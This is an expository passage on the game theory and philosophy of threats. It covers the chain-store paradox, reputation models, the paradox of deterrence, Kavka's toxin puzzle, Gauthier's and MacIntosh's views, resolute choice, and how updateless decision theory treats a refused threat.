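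Milgrom and Roberts point out that this argument assumes entrants don't learn from the chain's record. Even if the chain had fought every previous entrant, the next one would still trust the theory and expect the chain to share the market, although the theory rules out such a record. Selten himself expected well-informed players to disregard the theory's recommendation, and he thought that explaining why would require a theory of limited rationality.

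### How a small doubt restores the threat

Two papers published together in 1982 kept the players fully rational but made them uncertain about each other. In Kreps and Wilson (1982), *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, rivals think there is a small chance that the incumbent firm enjoys fighting and will fight every time. Milgrom and Roberts assume instead that fighting always costs the firm money, but that rivals suspect it might be following a simple rule of fighting everyone. Both assumptions lead to much the same result. Below, an *unrelenting* threatener punishes every refusal, and an *ordinary* threatener has the payoffs of the running game.

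Let *p* be the probability the targets assign to the threatener being unrelenting. An ordinary threatener will relent in the last encounter, so the last target complies if *p* is at least 0.4, the same threshold as in a single encounter.

When *p* is below 0.4 and the second-last target has refused, an ordinary threatener has to randomise, because neither always punishing nor never punishing is stable. If an ordinary threatener always punished at this point, the last target would learn nothing from the punishment and would refuse, so the threatener would lose 1 for no return. If an ordinary threatener never punished at this point, a punishment would prove that the threatener was unrelenting. The last target would then comply, so an ordinary threatener could gain 3 by punishing after all.

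It will randomise only if punishing and relenting are equally good. Punishing lowers the threatener's payoff by 1, so it must lead the last target to comply a quarter of the time, which raises the threatener's payoff by 1 on average. The last target will also randomise only if it is indifferent, so the punishment must have raised its estimate to exactly 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the estimate after a punishment is *p* divided by the overall probability of a punishment. That overall probability must therefore be *p*/0.4. The second-last target complies if the overall probability is at least 0.4, which requires *p* to be at least 0.4², or 0.16.

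Each additional encounter multiplies the threshold by 0.4, so with *n* encounters left, including the present one, a target complies if *p* is above 0.4ⁿ. The thresholds fall quickly, as the table shows for a series of 20 targets.

| Initial chance that the threatener is unrelenting | Fewest encounters left for targets to be sure to comply | Ordinary threatener's expected total |
|---|---|---|
| None | They never comply | 0 |
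| 1 in 1,000,000 | 16 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 52 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 60 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 72 |

If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the threatener always punishes refusal, the first 15 targets comply. If the first one refused, an ordinary threatener would lose 1 by punishing it and keep an expected 56 from the other 19. The sixteenth target refuses because the overall probability of punishment has fallen to about 39 per cent, just below the 40 per cent needed to deter it. If it is punished, the next target's estimate of the chance that the threatener always punishes rises from 1 per cent to about 2.6 per cent. That target is then indifferent between complying and refusing, and complies a quarter of the time. Once the threatener relents, everyone knows it is ordinary and every remaining target refuses. In these final encounters, an ordinary threatener does no better on average by punishing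 than by relenting, so it makes no sacrifice even here.

A larger penalty lowers all these thresholds. If a punished target lost 100 instead of 10, the last target would comply at any *p* above 4 per cent, and a suspicion of 1 per cent would make every target except the last comply.

Patience also matters. Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary threatener who discounts the future too heavily gives way at the first refusal, and targets then comply only if they would have complied in a single encounter. With the running game's payoffs, this happens when δ is below 1/5, the same cut-off as in the endless game.

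Kreps and Wilson acknowledge that reputation is fragile in their model, since relenting once destroys it, but they suggest that this fragility helps make it powerful. If targets overlooked an occasional lapse, the threatener would lose less by relenting and would be more tempted to do so. They also conclude that a firm facing many rivals does not need commitment devices that actually make fighting its best response. Its preparations only have to make fighting possible and perhaps make rivals think it more likely that fighting is its best response.

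### Which doubt, and how much of it?

Reputation can make punishment worthwhile even when no target doubts the threatener's payoffs. Milgrom and Roberts construct a case with two targets in which the threatener is ordinary and both targets know it, but the threatener is unsure whether the second target knows. The first target still complies. To see why, take the running game's payoffs and suppose the threatener thinks there is a one-half probability that the second target is uninformed, and that an uninformed target thinks an unrelenting threatener and an ordinary one equally likely. If the first target refuses and the threatener relents, the second target will know the threatener is ordinary and refuse too. If the threatener punishes, an uninformed second target still sees a 50 per cent chance of punishment and pays 4. Punishing therefore earns −1 + ½ × 4 = 1 on average, so the threatener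 would do it, and the first target gives in. Selten's argument depends on the payoffs being *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end.

Rosenthal had already proposed a different solution to the paradox. He thinks that players should treat other people's later moves as uncertain, since people make mistakes, skip the analysis or reason by other principles, and that a move is less predictable when less depends on it. The last rival in Selten's game then isn't quite sure that the chain will share the market, so it has a little less to gain by entering. The chain therefore has a little less to lose by fighting the second-to-last rival, which makes that rival less sure that the chain will share. Over enough towns, these small doubts can compound until most rivals stay out.

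Kreps and Wilson object that this approach makes ad hoc assumptions about how rivals behave, but admit that their own makes ad hoc assumptions about what rivals believe. They suspect that a theorist could obtain almost any outcome by choosing the right small uncertainty, and say that nothing in game theory helps with the choice. This seriously limits the models, which show that a tiny suspicion of the right kind is enough to make a threat work, but not that targets have that suspicion or would read a run of punishments as evidence for it.

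Evidence from business is suggestive at best. Milgrom and Roberts cite official studies in Britain and the United States that found shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers, but they add that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter later entrants. In a Japanese-language survey, *チェーンストア・パラドックスとは何か*, 末廣 (2003) writes that Selten's claim that people would in practice fight to keep rivals out prompted both empirical and theoretical research. Experiments could in principle distinguish the explanations. Backward induction predicts refusals from the first encounter onwards. The models with a small doubt predict compliance until near the end, then some refusals and punishments, and no more compliance after the threatener first relents.

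### What a patient threatener can count on

The results so far describe particular equilibria. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a result that covers every Nash equilibrium of a game between one long-lived player and a series of short-lived ones. The *Stackelberg payoff* is what the long-lived player would earn by committing to the fixed strategy that is best for it to commit to. In the running game, that strategy is to punish every refusal, and the payoff is 4 per encounter. If the short-lived players give any positive probability to a type that always plays this strategy, the long-lived player's average payoff has a lower bound that approaches the Stackelberg payoff as the player becomes more patient.

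*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) traces the proof to the observation that, if the long-lived player always acts as the committed type would, the others can fail to respond accordingly only a limited number of times. In the running game, a target refuses only if it thinks punishment is at most 40 per cent likely. When punishment follows, later targets must multiply their estimate that the threatener is unrelenting by at least 1/0.4, or 2.5. Five punished refusals raise an initial estimate of 1 per cent to about 98 per cent, after which nobody refuses. An ordinary threatener can always imitate an unrelenting one, so in any equilibrium it earns at least what it would if all five refusals came at the start. That is an average of 5δ⁵ − 1 per encounter, or about 1.95 when δ is 0.9 and 3.75 when δ is 0.99.

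Milgrom and Roberts derive a similar limit on how many entrants a consistently aggressive firm will face, regardless of how many could enter. In one of their examples, the limit is 4 entrants if the suspicion is about one in a thousand and 14 if it is about one in a billion.

Levine and Fudenberg add that the result needs modifying when players move in sequence, because different strategies may then look the same to an observer. A customer who never buys from a shop never learns whether its goods are sound, so an honest shop may be unable to show that it is honest. The running game is also sequential, and targets who comply never learn whether the threatener would have punished them. This does not harm the threatener, because its threat goes untested only when the target has paid.

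The theorem also assumes that the game is likely to continue whatever the short-lived players do. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* points out that in many settings their choices affect whether the game continues.

### Targets that resist

Outsiders can change whether carrying out a threat is worthwhile by paying targets to refuse. Li and Pei (2021) find that in the entry game a small subsidy to entrants makes an incumbent with a reputation to build fight more, while a large one removes its reason to fight. The running game may explain both effects. A small payment raises the probability of punishment needed to keep a target indifferent, so a threatener that randomises has to punish more often. Once the payment reaches 6, refusing is at least as good for the target as complying, even if punishment is certain, and above 6 punishing cannot secure compliance.

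A target that expects to meet the same threatener again may want a reputation of its own. Kreps and Wilson analyse this case by adding a small chance that the target is stubborn and would refuse even if punishment were certain. An ordinary threatener and an ordinary target may then fight round after round, each hoping the other will give in first. In each round, each has a small probability of yielding. The fight may leave both worse off, even though each could have stopped at any time.

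The contest can favour one side. Suppose that encounters are very frequent and each side initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other will never yield. With the running game's payoffs, by Kreps and Wilson's formula, an ordinary target gives in immediately about 99 per cent of the time. A round of fighting leaves the target 6 worse off than complying would, while it leaves the threatener only 1 worse off than relenting would. Each stands to gain 4 a round if the other yields. The two sides would start on equal terms if the threatener thought there was about a 46 per cent chance, rather than 1 per cent, that the target would never yield.

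### Punishments that reputation cannot explain

In the chain-store models, an ordinary threatener always relents in the last encounter, whatever it has done before. A threatener that punishes there must have some other motive, have bound itself, or be following a policy for reasons that don't depend on later gains.

Reputation also gives no reason to punish in secret. Suppose, in the endless game, that later targets find out with probability *m* if the threatener relents, and go on complying if they hear nothing. Relenting then loses, on average, only a share *m* of the value of later compliance. When δ is 0.9 that value is 36, so punishing pays if *m* is more than about 3 per cent. When δ is 0.5 the value is 4, and *m* has to exceed 25 per cent. Punishing is a loss if nobody will ever find out, or if later targets find out but think their own situation is too different for the episode to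 be relevant.

The hardest case is a country that has been destroyed by a nuclear attack. Before the attack, it had good reason to want its enemy to expect retaliation, but reputation now gives it no reason to retaliate, because it has no later encounters in which a record of retaliating could help it.

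## If it was rational to make a threat, is it rational to carry it out?

The destroyed country's predicament is an example of what philosophers call the *paradox of deterrence*. To isolate it, they imagine a threatener with no commitment device and no later encounters in which a reputation could help. The target can tell whether the threatener really intends to carry out the threat, so bluffing won't work. If the target refuses, the threatener is still free to relent.

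In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Kavka imagined a nation that expects spies or leaks to expose any bluff. A real intention to retaliate would very probably prevent an attack. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody. Kavka thought few actual situations fit this description, because bluffing usually has some chance of success.

Suppose we adapt the running game so that nine targets in ten comply with a threatener who sincerely intends to punish refusal, and none comply otherwise. A threatener who forms this intention, and would act on it, gets 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5 on average. Without the intention, the threatener gets 0. But if a target refuses, the threatener gets −1 by punishing and 0 by relenting.

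### Three claims that cannot all be true

Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, sets out the paradox as three claims:

1. Punishing a refusal would be irrational, because it does harm without enough benefit to make up for it.
2. Forming the intention to punish is rational, because nothing else will reliably deter.
3. If it would be irrational to do something in a certain situation, it is irrational to form the intention to do it should that situation arise.

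Each claim is plausible, but any two contradict the third. We will call the claim about intentions and acts the *link principle*. It seems obvious because an intention usually matters only through the act it leads to, so a verdict on the act is also a verdict on the intention. Deterrent intentions are unusual because they have what Kavka calls *autonomous effects*, which don't depend on anyone carrying the intention out. If the target complies because the intention exists, the threatener never acts on it.

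The link principle also has a psychological counterpart, on which a rational agent *cannot* intend to do what it knows it will have conclusive reason not to do. One can accept this and still reject the link principle, as Kavka does.

Kavka first presented the paradox as one about morality, with "wrong" in place of "irrational". The two versions can differ, because a nation that cares nothing for foreigners and wants revenge might be rational to retaliate even though retaliating is wrong. The payoffs in the running example already include everything the threatener cares about, so the question there is only about rationality.

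### Does a rational intention make the act rational?

In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that retaliating can be rational. He accepted the link principle and that forming the intention to retaliate is rational, so he had to reject the claim that retaliating is irrational. He did not dispute that retaliating leaves the threatener worse off than relenting.

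*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs Gauthier's argument by comparing two kinds of agent. One always picks the act with the best consequences. The other picks the best disposition to have and then acts on it. A target who can read intentions will usually give way to the second agent but never to the first, so in the running game the second averages 3.5 and the first gets 0. Gauthier thinks that if the purpose of rationality is to serve an agent's aims, the second agent is the rational one, and its acts are rational because the disposition behind them is.

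Kavka replies that a trait can benefit the person who has it without being rational. Suppose an eccentric billionaire gave a fortune to everyone who had some plainly irrational trait. People would have reason to acquire the trait, but the acts it led to would be as irrational as before. Similarly, in a world full of targets who give in to irrational punishers, people can benefit from being irrational.

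Another objection, which MacIntosh credits to Mark Vorobej, keeps Gauthier's standard but concerns when to apply it. Before the target answers, the best disposition is to punish refusal, but after a refusal, it is to relent. If an act is rational when it follows from the best disposition, the threatener should therefore switch dispositions and relent. Gauthier regarded this as counting the refusal twice, since the threatener had already allowed for it when choosing to threaten. MacIntosh answers that the situation has changed, because the disposition might have deterred the target when the threatener chose it but can now only lead to punishment.

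Brams and Kilgour, who study deterrence with game theory, think Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees that the threatener will carry out the threat. Such a commitment would reintroduce the commitment device that the paradox excludes.

### One verdict for the intention and another for the act

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, rejects the link principle. He treats forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow as two acts and judges each on its own merits. He holds that in a genuine case of the paradox, the threatener should form the intention but should not carry it out. Gauthier had called it inconsistent to accept a deterrent policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Lewis answers, "My opposed judgments are consistent because I make them about different things." He regrets that forming the intention may cause the retaliation.

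It may seem harder to split the verdict on a person. Lewis imagines missile crews who have formed the intention to retaliate because it is the best way to protect their country. They are benefactors of everyone they protect, and they stand ready to commit a pointless massacre. Lewis calls such a person a strange mixture of good and evil, and sees no need for a single overall verdict. (He also thinks that the paradox has nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised.)

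This answer lets the threatener keep the benefit of the intention without having to defend the punishment. It doesn't explain how a rational threatener could form the intention if it already agrees with Lewis that it should relent. Kavka thinks it cannot do so while remaining fully rational. It would have to expose itself to influences that make it less rational in the right way, and he suggests that reading Gauthier might be enough. Such an agent is rational when it sets out to change itself and irrational if it later retaliates, which Kavka finds odd but not incoherent.

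Lewis considers a related difficulty in a note. An intention seems to combine beliefs and desires, so a person who implants an intention to retaliate must implant some desire to retaliate. Retaliating would then satisfy a real desire, which seems to make it rational after all. Lewis replies that if the new desire did not fit with the person's other desires, retaliating would be rational only in a minimal sense.

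### The toxin puzzle

One could also keep the link principle and deny that forming the intention is rational. This view agrees with backward induction, and *Gauthier on Deterrence* (1986) sets out the same reasoning for two nuclear powers. The threatener does not get the 3.5, but on this view it makes no mistake, because it could never have sincerely intended to punish.

People form intentions all the time, so it is strange that someone with a very good reason to form one should be unable to. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, tests whether this can happen, using a case that involves no threat. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be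 in your account hours before the time for drinking. You are then free to change your mind. The contract forbids you to hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

You would gladly suffer a day's illness for a million dollars. But you know that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and that drinking can't change that. If you plan to change your mind once you have the money, you don't intend to drink. Repeating "I will drink that toxin" doesn't create the intention either. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions based on reasons for acting, not inner commands that people can issue at will, and you have no reason to drink. He compares this with belief, since people can't believe something merely because believing it would benefit them.

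In his later book, Kavka uses the puzzle against Gauthier. He argues that even if you somehow formed the intention and collected the money, drinking the toxin would still be pointless, so it would be irrational to carry out an intention that it was rational to form. If the link principle fails here, Kavka sees no reason to trust it for threats.

Gauthier replies in a 1994 paper that you should drink the toxin. He imagines you having yourself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in your mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of intention, a bad night and a day's illness would be worth enduring for a million dollars. Simply deciding to drink would get you the same money without the bad night, so Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

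The puzzle is good evidence that wanting to have an intention is not enough to produce it. It is weaker evidence against Gauthier, because whether you can intend to drink depends on whether you expect to have a reason to drink, and he and Kavka disagree about whether you would have one. Someone who sincerely shared Gauthier's view of reasons could form the intention, collect the million and be ill for a day, though Kavka would say that this person had profited from a mistake.

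### The harvest and the lane

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) still thinks that one should drink the toxin, but he has changed his mind about threats. He explains the difference with two stories about neighbouring farmers.

In a story Gauthier adapts from Hume, one farmer's crops will be ready next week and another's a week later. Both do better if they harvest together, but the second farmer will help the first only if she expects him to help her in return. He is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he is a poor liar. Suppose he gets 5 if he harvests alone, 8 if they help each other, and 10 if she helps him and he leaves without helping her. (The numbers come from a later variant of the story.) Once she has helped him, returning the help leaves him 2 worse off. If he thinks this would make returning it irrational, he can't sincerely assure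 her that he will, so she doesn't help him and he gets 5.

Gauthier argues that the farmer should judge his way of deliberating by all its effects, including the assurances it lets him give. He should honour an assurance if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never given it. Returning the help gives him 8, which is more than the 5 he would have had without the assurance. Drinking the toxin passes the same test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

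In the second story, a lane runs from the public road past one farm to another. The two farmers have shared the work of maintaining the stretch they both use. The farmer at the far end now proposes to stop helping, because the nearer farmer needs that stretch anyway and will maintain it alone. The nearer farmer threatens to let the lane decay if his neighbour stops, though he would rather do all the work than have no usable lane. If the neighbour stops anyway and he carries out the threat, he is worse off than if he had never made it, since he would then have maintained the lane himself.

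The table compares the first farmer's payoffs in the harvest story with the threatener's payoffs in the running game.

| | Never made the commitment | Carries it out | Goes back on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance, after the neighbour has helped | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Threat, after the target has refused | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Going back on the commitment is the best choice in both rows, so a theory that compares only the choices still open treats them alike. Gauthier's test separates them because the assurance has already brought its benefit by the time the farmer must honour it, while the threatener has to punish only if the threat has failed. By this test, carrying out a costly threat that stands alone is always irrational, and a rational agent who knows this can't sincerely make one. Gauthier now accepts that punishing is irrational in these cases. He still accepts the link principle, so he gives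 up the claim that forming the intention to punish is rational.

Under Gauthier's earlier theory, the threatener was to look back and ask whether making the threat had been a good bet. Gauthier grants that it can be a good bet even when the threatener expects a refusal, as in the running game with compliance at 30 per cent. But the threatener made the threat believing it was the best course of action, and the refusal shows that it wasn't. He argues that punishing now would mean ignoring that knowledge.

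This argument is not conclusive, because a good bet can lose. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, notes that an agent who follows the earlier theory would drop the threat only if it learned it had misjudged the odds. The new theory also has a drawback, since it protects the agent from an unlikely loss by ruling out a bet that would probably have won. In the running game with 90 per cent compliance, the agent gives up an average of 3.5 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing 1.

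The same reasoning excludes some assurances. In a variant of the harvest, there is a 20 per cent chance that returning the help will leave the first farmer with 0 instead of 8. An assurance that he will help whatever happens is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 to him, which is better than 5. But if he is unlucky, honouring it leaves him with 0, so under Gauthier's test he should not honour it. The only promise he could sincerely make is to help if he is lucky. His neighbour gets 10 if he returns her help, 0 if he doesn't and 9 if she never helps him, so that promise is worth only 8 to her and she refuses. The test therefore excludes commitments that might leave the agent worse off than if it had never made them. These normally include threats and can include risky assurances.

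### Threats as part of a policy

Gauthier regards some of these exclusions as too strict and relaxes them by changing what the agent compares. A firm may have a general policy of retaliating when competitors cut their prices. When one of them does, retaliating may cost the firm more than it gains, even counting the effect on its reputation. But because the threat is part of a general policy, Gauthier says that retaliating is rational if the firm is better off carrying out the policy than it would have been with no policy at all.

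In the running game, a threatener that applies such a policy to 100 targets, of whom 30 comply, ends up 50 ahead. By Gauthier's test, it acts rationally in punishing even the hundredth target for refusing, although reputation could not justify that punishment. If only 15 had complied, the threatener would finish 25 behind and punishing the last target would be irrational, so a target who knew that record would have no reason to fear the threat.

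The exception does not cover what Gauthier calls an *apocalyptic* threat, one that would be disastrous for the threatener to carry out. The disaster would outweigh everything the policy had gained or could expect to gain, so a rational agent could not sincerely adopt a policy that included such a threat, however unlikely the threat was to fail. The nuclear threat that began the debate therefore remains irrational on Gauthier's final view. He adds that threat policies may benefit the threatener only against people who are not fully rational, since a rational response to a would-be threatener may be a policy of resisting threats.

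Critics who look only at consequences will object that the threatener keeps what the 30 targets paid whether or not it punishes the last one. Gauthier's answer requires judging the policy, so whether a punishment is rational depends largely on where one policy ends and another begins. A punishment that would be irrational after a single threat becomes rational, with the same effects, if it is part of a profitable series.

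### Changing what the threatener wants

MacIntosh thinks that both of Gauthier's theories collapse into the view they were meant to replace. He calls this the *reversion problem*, and it extends Vorobej's objection to assurances. Gauthier tells the farmer to deliberate in whatever way makes his life go best. Before the harvest, that means being someone who returns help. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer's life will go better if he becomes someone who doesn't. His desires have not changed, but the way of deliberating that best satisfies them now leads him to take the 10 and leave. A neighbour who foresees this won't help him.

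Gauthier suggested to MacIntosh in correspondence that an agent whose commitments would lapse in this way never had the most advantageous way of deliberating, since others would know that it wouldn't keep them. MacIntosh agrees, but he doesn't think an agent's way of deliberating can be stable while it is still judged by the agent's original desires.

His remedy is to change the desires. Someone who wants to minimise all harm, and who can deter an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, should come to want to minimise all harm except the harm of carrying out that threat. In the running game, suppose the threatener comes to attach a value of 2 to carrying out its threats. Punishing then brings −1 + 2 = 1, and relenting still brings 0. The threatener can sincerely intend to punish because it would now prefer punishing to relenting after a refusal. It has no reason to change back, since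 that would be a loss by its new desires. Its old desires also favoured the change, which was worth 3.5 on average by the original payoffs.

MacIntosh thus accepts the link principle and agrees that forming the intention is rational. He denies that punishing would be irrational, but for a different reason from Gauthier's in 1984. He rejects an assumption behind all three claims, that the threatener's aims stay fixed. Once its aims have changed, the threatener prefers punishing to relenting, so by Schelling's criterion it is only giving a warning. MacIntosh has shown how a rational agent might come to prefer carrying out its threat, but he does not claim that an agent can rationally act against the desires it has when it acts.

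The hardest part of this proposal to accept is how the agent's desires are supposed to change. MacIntosh argues that it would be perfectly rational to change them through hypnosis or a pill, but that a fully rational agent would not need to. Its desires would change automatically when changing them was advantageous, much as its beliefs respond to evidence. Someone offered the toxin deal would then come to want to drink the toxin. Many philosophers would regard that as bad faith, as MacIntosh expects. Kavka's comparison with belief also counts against this view, because evidence bears on whether a belief is true, whereas the million dollars has no bearing on whether the toxin is worth drinking.

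### Resolute choice

On another view, the threatener keeps its original desires and acts against them when its plan requires it. Edward McClennen defended this idea, known as *resolute choice*, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will later prefer and considers only plans that it expects to follow. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the outset and follows it. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou describes resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's current preferences.

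Andreou examines several arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. According to some, it can be rational not to reopen a question one has already settled. According to others, like Gauthier's, an agent should judge its way of deliberating as a whole, and a beneficial way of deliberating may sometimes lead it to choose what it does not prefer. Andreou also suggests that verdicts on acts and on ways of deliberating conflict only when people judge one as a whole and the other moment by moment. This challenges Lewis, whose opposed verdicts depend on separating what the agent does today from what it does tomorrow.

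If resoluteness is possible, giving up payoff for a commitment device may be, as Andreou puts it, "needlessly roundabout". Suppose 90 per cent of targets comply with a threatener they believe will punish. A threatener that can show its resolve averages 3.5, while one that has to give up 1 unit for a device averages 2.5. A sophisticated threatener without a device gets 0.

Andreou's main examples concern cooperation and self-control, such as saving small amounts for retirement even though each month one would rather put it off. Someone who keeps to that plan ends up with a comfortable retirement, but a threatener who carries out its threat after a refusal ends up with −1, which is worse than having had no plan. One can therefore defend resoluteness about savings and assurances but reject it for failed threats, as Gauthier did in 1994, at least for threats that aren't part of a profitable policy.

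Extending resoluteness to failed threats requires rejecting the claim that punishing is irrational, as Gauthier did in 1984, and explaining why a refusal should not change the threatener's mind. Kavka thinks it should. Rational people revise their plans when a lot is at stake and they learn something relevant, and the threatener has learned that the benefit it hoped for is out of reach. A resolute threatener can reply that its plan already specified what to do after a refusal, and that it had counted the cost when it judged the plan worth adopting. On this view, evidence that the threatener had misjudged the odds would justify dropping the plan, but a single refusal is weak evidence of that. Updateless decision theory treats everything an agent observes the same way.

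## What does updateless decision theory say after a threat has been refused?

Updateless decision theory extends the resolute threatener's attitude to plans that an agent never made but would have wanted to make.

The usual alternative is *causal decision theory*, on which standard game theory relies. A causal reasoner compares acts by what each would cause. In the standard version, according to *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, the agent keeps its current probability for anything causally upstream of the act, and only what lies downstream can change. The target's refusal is upstream of the threatener's choice, so the threatener treats it as settled, compares −1 for carrying out the threat with 0 for relenting, and relents.

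Evidential decision theory gives the same answer here. An evidential reasoner treats its choice as evidence about the rest of the world, which can matter when another player thinks in a similar way. But this threatener has already seen the refusal, so its choice can't be evidence that the target complied.

### Choosing a policy from the prior

Wei Dai, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, proposed updateless decision theory in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives a string of memories and sensory data and must return an output. In this setup, the world is a larger program that runs the algorithm, perhaps in several places. The algorithm's choice of output determines what happens wherever it receives the same input, and may also influence the actions of anyone who predicts that choice.

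Dai's first example is *counterfactual mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March. A reliable predictor named Omega tosses a coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and sees heads. Paying now brings it nothing, so a causal or evidential reasoner keeps the money. Dai's algorithm pays, because when the policies are compared as of before the toss, paying leaves the agent with $5,050 on average and keeping the money leaves it with $100.

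An agent that pays after seeing heads is in much the same position as a threatener that punishes a refusal. Each loses by following a policy whose benefit would have come in a case that did not occur. Gauthier's 1994 test rules out both acts because each leaves the agent worse off than if it had never had the policy.

An updateless agent still uses evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an AI has to state the probability that each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls will be red. The best policy is to give the proportion of red balls among those remaining, which is also what an agent that updated its beliefs would do. An updateless agent's policy can respond to observations in any way, but the agent ranks policies by the probabilities it assigned before observing anything.

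McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula. Let *f* be a mapping from every possible observation to an action, and let *E* be a complete history of the world. *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent implements *f*, and *U*(*E*) is the history's value to the agent. The expected utility of the mapping is

*EU*(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*),

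where the sum runs over all possible histories. The agent finds the mapping *f*\* with the highest expected utility. When it then observes *X*, it does *f*\*(*X*). It never has to calculate again.

In Dai's original version, the agent chose each act separately. On observing *X*, it picked the output *Y* with the highest value of Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) *U*(*E*). Dai had assumed, in a passage that *UDT1.01* quotes, that choosing each act well would somehow produce the best overall strategy, but later found an apparent counterexample.

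LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the theory illustrates the problem with a coin toss. The agent sees how the coin landed and chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If it thinks the chance that it would have chosen $10 in the other case is more than two-thirds, choosing $10 now has the higher expected value. It can therefore settle for $10 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that compares whole mappings from coin results to choices picks "always $20", which is worth $20.

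A threat can fail in the same way, because making a demand and punishing a refusal have value only together. Suppose making the demand lowers the threatener's payoff by 0.1, and half of all targets comply if the threatener will punish a refusal, but none do otherwise.

| | Punish if refused | Relent if refused |
|---|---|---|
| Make the demand | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Keep quiet | 0 | 0 |

A threatener that considers each act separately and expects to relent will not make the threat. If it expects not to make the threat, it has no reason to prefer punishing to relenting, so its payoff may stay at 0, whereas it would get 1.4 by choosing the whole policy at once.

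### The same refusal, before and after

Leave out the cost of the demand and suppose again that targets foresee the policy. If the policy is to punish refusals, they comply with prior probability *q*. If it is to relent, they refuse. Then

*EU*(punish) = 4*q* − (1 − *q*) = 5*q* − 1, and *EU*(relent) = 0.

When *q* is 0.5, the policy of punishing refusal is worth 1.5, so the threatener adopts it. If the target then refuses, a causal reasoner replaces the 0.5 with 0 and finds that punishing is worth −1. An updateless threatener also knows that the target has refused and that punishing will lower its payoff by 1, but it uses this knowledge only to look up which action its policy specifies. The policy is still worth 1.5 under the prior, so it punishes.

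When *q* is 0.1, the policy is worth −0.5 and the threatener never adopts it. If it made the demand anyway as a bluff, it would relent when refused. Its decision depends on whether *q* is above the break-even compliance rate of 0.2, and is the same before and after the refusal.

LessWrong describes this as giving up subgame perfection. In its example, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals something small. A causal reasoner would not punish him. On the updateless view, it is rational for Alice to be someone who follows through if Bob is unlikely to steal from such a person. The pair (punish, comply), which backward induction eliminated, is therefore available again.

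A causal reasoner that could bind itself beforehand would do so when 5*q* − 1 is positive, the same inequality, and would then carry out the same punishments. LessWrong describes an updateless agent as behaving as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of them all in advance. Like a resolute threatener, it doesn't need a commitment device, as long as targets can recognise its policy as easily as they could recognise a device.

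Causal and updateless threateners act differently if the chance to bind comes late. Suppose the target reads the threatener's program on Monday and settles on an answer. On Tuesday, before hearing the answer, the threatener gets the chance to bind itself to punish a refusal. A causal threatener declines, because the answer is already fixed and binding can only do harm. An updateless threatener will punish a refusal, because what the target read on Monday depended on what the program does. The same split appears in counterfactual mugging, as described on LessWrong. A causal reasoner will agree to pay if asked before Omega has scanned it, but not after the scan, even if the coin is still in the air.

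### Does a refusal show that the policy was a mistake?

Gauthier argued that it does. An updateless threatener can reply, as a resolute one would, that it counted the chance of a refusal when it chose the policy. This reply needs more care if *q* is uncertain. Suppose the threatener thinks it equally likely that 90 per cent of targets would comply and that only 10 per cent would. One threat is still worth 1.5 on average. If the first target refuses, the probability that only 10 per cent would comply rises to 90 per cent, and the chance that a second target would comply falls to 18 per cent, just below break-even. The best policy is to punish the first refusal and then make no more threats, because a policy of relenting whenever a refusal suggests that threats don't work would spare any first target who refused, and targets who foresaw this would not comply.

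This answers the charge that the theory ignores evidence, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only the remaining consequences matter. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz takes that position in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticizes a close relative of updateless decision theory. He discusses a case in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a second box if it expects a person to leave $1,000 in an open one. People who leave the $1,000 usually get the million, and those who take it usually get only the $1,000. Schwarz still thinks that taking it is rational, because it makes the person $1,000 richer whatever is in the other box. In his view, a type of agent doing well does not show that its choices are rational.

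The disagreement is sharper when the threatener has more to lose. If it would lose a million instead of 1 by carrying out the threat, the policy would benefit it on average only if fewer than about four targets in a million refused. An updateless threatener that was confident of this would adopt the policy, and if it then met one of those few targets, it would carry out the threat and lose the million. Gauthier's final theory excludes apocalyptic threats of this kind.

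### Which prior counts?

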